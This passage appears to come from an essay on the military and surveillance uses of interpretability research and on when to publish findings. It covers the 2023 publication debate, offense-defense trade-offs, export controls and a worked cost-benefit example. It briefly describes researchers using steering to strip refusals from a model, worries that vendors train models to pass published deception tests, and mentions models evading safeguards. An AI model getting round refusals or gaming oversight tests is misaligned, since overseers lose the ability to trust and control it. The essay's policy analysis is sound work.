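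Researchers could contribute a lot to rules of this kind. For example, the radar studies show how to test whether a recogniser depends on the ground around a vehicle, and a regulator could require that test before deployment in a new region. Interpretability researchers have an obvious role, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues name opacity as one of the main risks. But they also warn that militaries may draw civilian scientists into classified work and restrict what those scientists publish. This could happen to a researcher who becomes a trusted adviser.

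The Pentagon cannot escape a rule by changing suppliers, as it can a company's conditions. A Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require every company with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI deals, including OpenAI and Google, to report worrying behaviour by its models, such as evading safeguards. But the bill is about the security of the models and their makers, and it would not restrict which targets the military strikes or whom it watches. It was still a proposal in October 2026. There is no public evidence yet that researchers' advice has changed how an armed force uses a targeting system.

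### Have interpretability researchers taken a position?

No public record shows interpretability researchers, as a group, taking a position for or against military funding. The letters and union campaigns at Google brought together employees regardless of their speciality. Those who work on interpretability or related subjects have responded in opposite ways. Turner resigned over a military contract, while AE Studio recruited for DARPA.

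Broader associations have also been reluctant to speak. Turner describes trying to mobilise leading scientists at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI while the Pentagon was pressuring Anthropic. He was so disappointed that he called it the "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI" in one of his headings. This is only Turner's account, and an association whose members disagree may have good reasons to stay quiet.

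Research groups could achieve more by taking a shared position than by acting separately. Suppose only ten groups can build a certain tool for inspecting models. If one refuses military money, DARPA can choose among the other nine. If all ten insist on the right to publish failures, DARPA has to accept the condition, wait, or train its own people. Such an agreement would be hard to reach because some groups want to help the Pentagon, others need the money, and any group that dropped the condition would gain the contract.

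## Should interpretability findings be published in full?

A research group that wins the right to publish still has to decide how much to publish. It can release the method, the code and the trained models together, hold some of them back, or show the work only to people it trusts. Interpretability researchers argued about this choice in the spring of 2023. They worried about speeding up AI development in general and paid little attention to military uses or surveillance, but several of their arguments apply to these too.

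### The 2023 debate

Nate Soares was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, when he wrote *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supported interpretability research but urged researchers to keep their work closed once it could significantly advance the most capable models. He guessed that the field was not close to such insights and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected the field to come across large capability gains before it became good enough to make AI safe. He favoured a network of people in different organisations who would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to build stronger AI.

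Later that month, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) proposed deciding case by case. Researchers would compare how much a finding helps alignment with how much it could help someone build a stronger model. If it could help a lot with stronger models, they would first show it only to a few trusted people. Otherwise they would publish it widely. Hobbhahn and Chan placed two options between a private document and a major conference. One is a post on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where many readers care about alignment. The other is a paper on a preprint server, which reaches academics.

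They saw strong reasons to publish. Other people can build on the work, newcomers find the field, and unknown researchers earn a reputation. Researchers also check their results more carefully if strangers will read them. Later experience supports the last point. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study then found that both were partly correct but had used methods too different to compare.

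On the other side, Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways a finding could make AI models more capable. It might improve a model directly, though they knew of no case where making a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. It might inspire a new design, as work on induction heads inspired Hungry Hungry Hippos. A good diagnostic tool might also let engineers test improvements faster. They added that a few findings probably account for most of the effect, so researchers whose earlier papers were harmless shouldn't assume the next one will be.

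Researchers have disagreed about how much interpretability work to publish. One, who gave only his first name, Richard, would publish almost everything. Another, Lucius, thought that interpretability had not improved AI models much because it was still so bad, and that the understanding needed for alignment would probably also bring huge capability gains. He wanted confidentiality agreements in place before that happened. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, cared more about which projects people choose. He thought most research that would do direct harm if published was probably not worth doing. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* went further than any of them by treating capability gains as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability work.

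Readers were just as divided. One argued that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so publishing helps the smaller field catch up. On this view, a physicist who sees that a result could lead to a bomb should keep it secret, but a vague feeling that physics might lead to bombs is no reason to stop publishing physics. Another thought people overestimated the benefits of publishing and should recruit through invitation-only workshops instead.

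Someone replying to Soares made what is probably the best case for openness. They saw interpretability as a set of tools rather than one big insight, and tools get better when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. They would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models. Later events favour this view. Garg, who was outside the dashboard project, could show that counting words matched the dashboard's probes only because its invented conversations were available. If they had stayed private, an agency or a company might have gone on believing that the probes had found something special.

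### What changes when the user is an army or a police force

Some of these arguments apply unchanged to military use. Nobody can withdraw a published method, just as Google could not take back TensorFlow when it left Project Maven. Hobbhahn and Chan also worried that companies would train their models to pass published tests for deception. A vendor of targeting software could do the same if it knew a regulator would test its recogniser by blacking out the background. The regulator could publish the method but keep the test images secret.

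The ranking of risks changes much more. Hobbhahn and Chan considered foundational insights the most dangerous because they can lead to new designs. They considered techniques such as probing less dangerous because these usually don't. For surveillance, the order is nearly the reverse. A better theory of how transformers work would, like other general gains, mostly benefit civilians. A probe for political views wouldn't improve the model's general ability, but a censor could use it almost immediately. A researcher who followed the 2023 advice exactly could therefore withhold the theory and publish the probe.

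The argument about numbers is also weaker when applied to surveillance. It assumes a race between safety and capability in which publication helps the side with fewer people. Someone the police are watching isn't in that race, and a larger interpretability field would help her only if someone in it built a tool to protect people like her.

Members of Soares's network would agree not to build stronger AI, but building a detector that finds more vehicles in drone video might not break that promise. The network would therefore need a second promise covering military targeting and surveillance. Several companies that employ interpretability researchers now supply the Pentagon, and a researcher who shares a method with a trusted friend at one of them cannot expect the friend to control how the employer uses it.

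### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The framework in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) fits these cases better because it is about misuse rather than general capability. Publishing a finding can help people misuse a technology, but it can also help others protect against the misuse. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether the attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, for example by discovering it themselves, and on whether a good defence is possible.

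Attackers also need the skill to use what they read. Publication therefore matters most for those who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. A surveillance company with six good engineers might be in this group, whereas a village police force may be unable to train a probe even with instructions, and a large intelligence agency may not need the instructions.

Computer security researchers who find a flaw in a program have traditionally told the vendor, waited for a fix and then published the flaw. This usually favours defenders, because the vendor can send a patch to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that people in AI have adopted this conclusion without checking that the same conditions hold. There may be no patch for a harmful use of AI. The developers of Grover, a 2019 system that wrote fake news articles, argued that releasing it would help defenders because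 it was also good at detecting such articles. But detection protects readers only if the websites they use run the detector.

Military uses add a complication because people disagree about who the attacker is. An enemy might exploit a flaw in a tank detector to attack its owner, but a farmer might also paint his tractor so that the same detector ignores it, to defend himself. A researcher therefore has to say whom she wants to protect before applying the framework.

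### A weakness, a probe and a steering method

If a researcher finds that an academic radar recogniser trained on MSTAR relies on the grass around a tank, she has little reason to withhold the finding. Radar specialists have known about that fault for two decades, and the owner of a similar system can respond by collecting images on other ground. Publishing the test would also help people who live near a battlefield if it led an army to stop trusting a detector that mistakes tractors for tanks.

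When an army already uses the flawed system, an enemy could exploit a published flaw within days, for instance by parking tanks on gravel, while the army might need months to gather new radar images. A researcher who wants to protect the army's troops, or civilians whom a fooled system might hit, could report the flaw privately and publish later. Software researchers often give vendors about 90 days, which would probably be too short here. The researcher should still set a date, because an army that can delay publication forever has no pressing reason to fix the flaw. If she opposes the army's campaign, she may prefer to publish at once, and the framework doesn't settle which side deserves protection.

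The US Army's own research laboratory has been fairly relaxed about this kind of publication. It funded the study in which Ye and colleagues fooled a recogniser with a few simulated reflectors. The study also described a defence, and both the attack and the defence used a public dataset.

For a probe that reads a user's age or income, the likely attacker is an agency or an advertiser and the defender is the user. The attacker can ask a language model to infer these traits instead. The user has no similar way to see what a chatbot has assumed about her, and companies are more likely to show her if someone has published a working display. This favours publishing the method, but not releasing a probe trained on real people's conversations, because good labelled data is the hardest part to obtain and could expose the people in it. Chen and colleagues avoided the privacy risk by training on invented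 users.

Steering is the hardest of these cases. FitzGerald and colleagues used a technique from a published interpretability paper to reduce a military model's refusals. The usual defence in computer security is to patch the flaw, but a developer that has released a model's weights cannot patch the copies other people have downloaded. The attackers who gain are plausibly small companies or agencies that have a capable open model and want it to stop refusing, but cannot afford to retrain it properly.

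People who want to remove a model's refusals can often just pick a model that refuses less. Publishing a removal method also has a defensive benefit, because it shows developers and regulators that refusals in an open-weight model offer little protection. A developer who knows this can decide not to release a dangerous model. Withholding only the code would achieve little if a competent engineer could rewrite it from the description. Someone who discovered such a method today could reasonably warn the main developers before publishing, but would have a weak case for keeping it secret after that.

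### What conferences and colleagues ask for

Most researchers make these decisions with little guidance. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on language technology. Of the participants, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing, which was the most common answer, and another 22.7% said they tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse.

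Only 48 of the 256 people who started the survey finished it, nearly all of them in Europe or North America. Kaffee and colleagues point out that people interested in misuse were probably more likely to finish, so the true level of concern may be lower. (They did hear from at least one opponent, who wrote "Please don't ruin science.")

Participants rated how easily their own areas could be misused, from 1 to 5. Interpretability scored 3.0, in the lower half of the list. Participants linked it to manipulation and "ethics washing" (using ethical language to make something look better than it is), but not to surveillance or military use. The scores are weak evidence, since an area needed only three answers to be listed. Text mining scored lower, at 2.7, although much of an intelligence agency's work is sorting through text.

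Kaffee and colleagues turned the answers into a checklist of eight questions for researchers. The questions include whether companies or governments could use the work for surveillance and whether it has military applications. Others cover oppression, disinformation, ethics training, and whether an ethics board reviewed the work for dual use. But the paper's definition of dual use seems to leave out much military use. It covers harm that counts as "violence" but not "sanction", its term for violence that people in power see as justified, which is how most governments would describe their own air strikes.

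The dashboard for chatbot users shows the checklist's main limitation. In principle, a government could use the dashboard's probes for surveillance, and an army could use them too. The same is true of a spelling corrector, and the checklist includes no guidance on what should follow from these answers. It would be more informative to ask who could use the work to do something they couldn't do already. Still, a researcher who has to write down "surveillance" may notice a risk she had missed, and Kaffee and colleagues intend the list only as a starting point.

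According to *ETHICS WHITEPAPER* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, already evaluates submitted papers for ethical concerns, and the Association for Computational Linguistics has a checklist that covers matters such as a paper's ethical implications and the treatment of human annotators. A conference can ask for changes or reject a paper, but it has much less power over one that is already on a preprint server, where many researchers post their work before review. University ethics boards review research earlier, but Kaffee and colleagues note that they mostly examine harm to study participants and rarely a study's effects on society.

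Developers have also tried releasing work in stages. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only its smallest version, out of concern that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive text. By the time it released the largest in November, outsiders had trained and released a model of the same size. The delay gave people some months to study the risk, which may have been worthwhile, but it could not have lasted much longer. An interpretability group could similarly describe a method first, then release its code, and release trained probes last or not at all.

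Biology had a comparable case around 2012, when scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that the limits on publishing their papers lasted only a few months and ended after a revision. A freeze on US federal funding continued until 2017. Research funding was evidently easier to control than publication, which fits Nanda's view that the choice of project matters more than the choice to publish.

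### How export rules treat published research

Export rules have the force of law, but they do little to restrict open publication. The main US rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover technical information as well as goods. Showing controlled information to a foreign colleague inside a US laboratory can count as an export. But the rules generally exclude information that anyone can obtain freely. They also exclude fundamental research, such as the work AI Forge is meant to fund. A university can lose this exemption if it lets a sponsor block publication.

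A paper that anyone can read is normally outside export controls, but the same result may be covered if a researcher sends it privately to colleagues abroad. A general method for training probes would probably not need a licence for most countries, though details of a recogniser built for a particular weapon could well need one. A cautious university lawyer might therefore find it easier to approve full publication than sharing within a trusted network.

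The *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), from China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology, lists technologies that nobody may export and a larger number that may be exported only under restrictions. On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence, and of large models trained on sensitive national data.

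Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the draft exempts AI technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. A published method for making saliency maps would therefore stay free to use and share. A new finding about a listed technology might need approval before it is first published, because the exemption is for work that is already public. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), mentions simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that at least some new releases would need a licence.

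Public comments closed on 15 November, and the final rules may differ from the draft. If they follow it, both countries will leave published work mostly alone, but China will have more opportunity to stop a result before it is published. Neither set of rules is designed to protect people from their own government. A Chinese researcher could give a surveillance method to the Chinese police without exporting anything, as could an American researcher working with the FBI.

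### A worked decision

Suppose a group finds a way to train probes that detect a subject even when people avoid the usual words for it. (The numbers here are invented.) If the group publishes everything, chatbot companies will use the method to protect 300 people a year from users who are planning violence, and one government will use it to identify 1,000 of its critics.

Those totals seem to settle the matter against publishing, but they leave out what would happen otherwise. With their existing tools, the companies would protect 100 people, and the government would identify 950 critics. The group should compare the two counterfactual uplifts:

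net benefit = (300 − 100) − (1,000 − 950) = 150

So publication looks worthwhile. But if the government's other tools would find only 600 critics, the result would be 200 − 400 = −200, and the group should not publish in full. The two cases differ only in how many critics the government would find without the method.

The group could also share the method privately with a few companies. Suppose this would protect 150 of the 200 extra people, with a one-in-five chance that the method leaks to the government. If the government would find 950 critics without the method and 50 more with it, private sharing has an expected net benefit of 150 − 0.2 × 50 = 140 people.

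| Critics the government would find anyway | Publish in full | Share with a few companies | Tell nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 150 | 140 | 0 |
| 800 | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| 600 | −200 | 70 | 0 |

In the first row, publishing and private sharing are almost equal, and the value of letting outsiders check the method could easily decide between them. In the last row, private sharing is clearly better than the other two.

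The benefits, like the harms, should include only what publication adds. If the companies' existing tools would have protected 280 people, full publication would protect only 20 more, and even the government's small gain of 50 would outweigh that. Safety researchers may be tempted to count their method's total benefits but only the harm that publication adds.

The sum also gives equal weight to protecting one person and exposing one critic. If the group thinks exposing a critic is four times as bad, because the government imprisons its critics, the first result falls from 150 to 0. Some people would reject the calculation altogether because they believe nobody may trade a critic's freedom for a stranger's safety. They would still need the estimate of uplift, since a method that adds nothing to the government's abilities exposes no additional critics.

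The 950 is the hardest number to find because nobody has compared probes with the alternatives on disguised political speech. A group in this position could run that comparison on invented messages before publishing, and would learn far more from it than from a checklist.

### Keeping secrets from a state with its own laboratories

Secrecy protects people from a user they fear only if that user cannot get the knowledge another way. A large state usually can, by hiring researchers, buying a company, or stealing an unpublished document. The Chinese researchers who measured how much radar networks rely on clutter worked at a military university, and they needed nothing from Western safety researchers except methods that had been public for years. DARPA funds interpretability work directly and encourages universities to release it under an open licence.

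If civilian researchers keep quiet about a way to profile chatbot users, a state agency may rediscover it in secret, without journalists, courts or the people it profiles knowing that it is possible. Publication at least lets them look for it. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to challenge false claims. If independent researchers have published tests showing that saliency maps can mislead, it is easier to stop an official from approving a weapon because its maps look sensible.

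The case for withholding some material is stronger when the concern is smaller users. Many police forces and poorer governments do no AI research and depend on what they can download or buy. Withholding a ready-made tool could delay them by months or years, and longer if no vendor thinks the market is worth serving. The delay would be shorter where vendors read the same papers and build the tool themselves, as the citations in surveillance patents suggest they do.

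Secrecy occasionally works against a major state. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was less pure than they realised, wrongly ruled it out and relied on scarce heavy water, which probably slowed them down. Few laboratories could make the measurement then, and a delay of a year or two mattered during the war. Secrecy would not work in the same way for a general technique such as a sparse autoencoder, because thousands of people can build one. The nearest equivalent in interpretability would be a flaw in a recogniser that an army already uses, because only someone with access to the system could find it.
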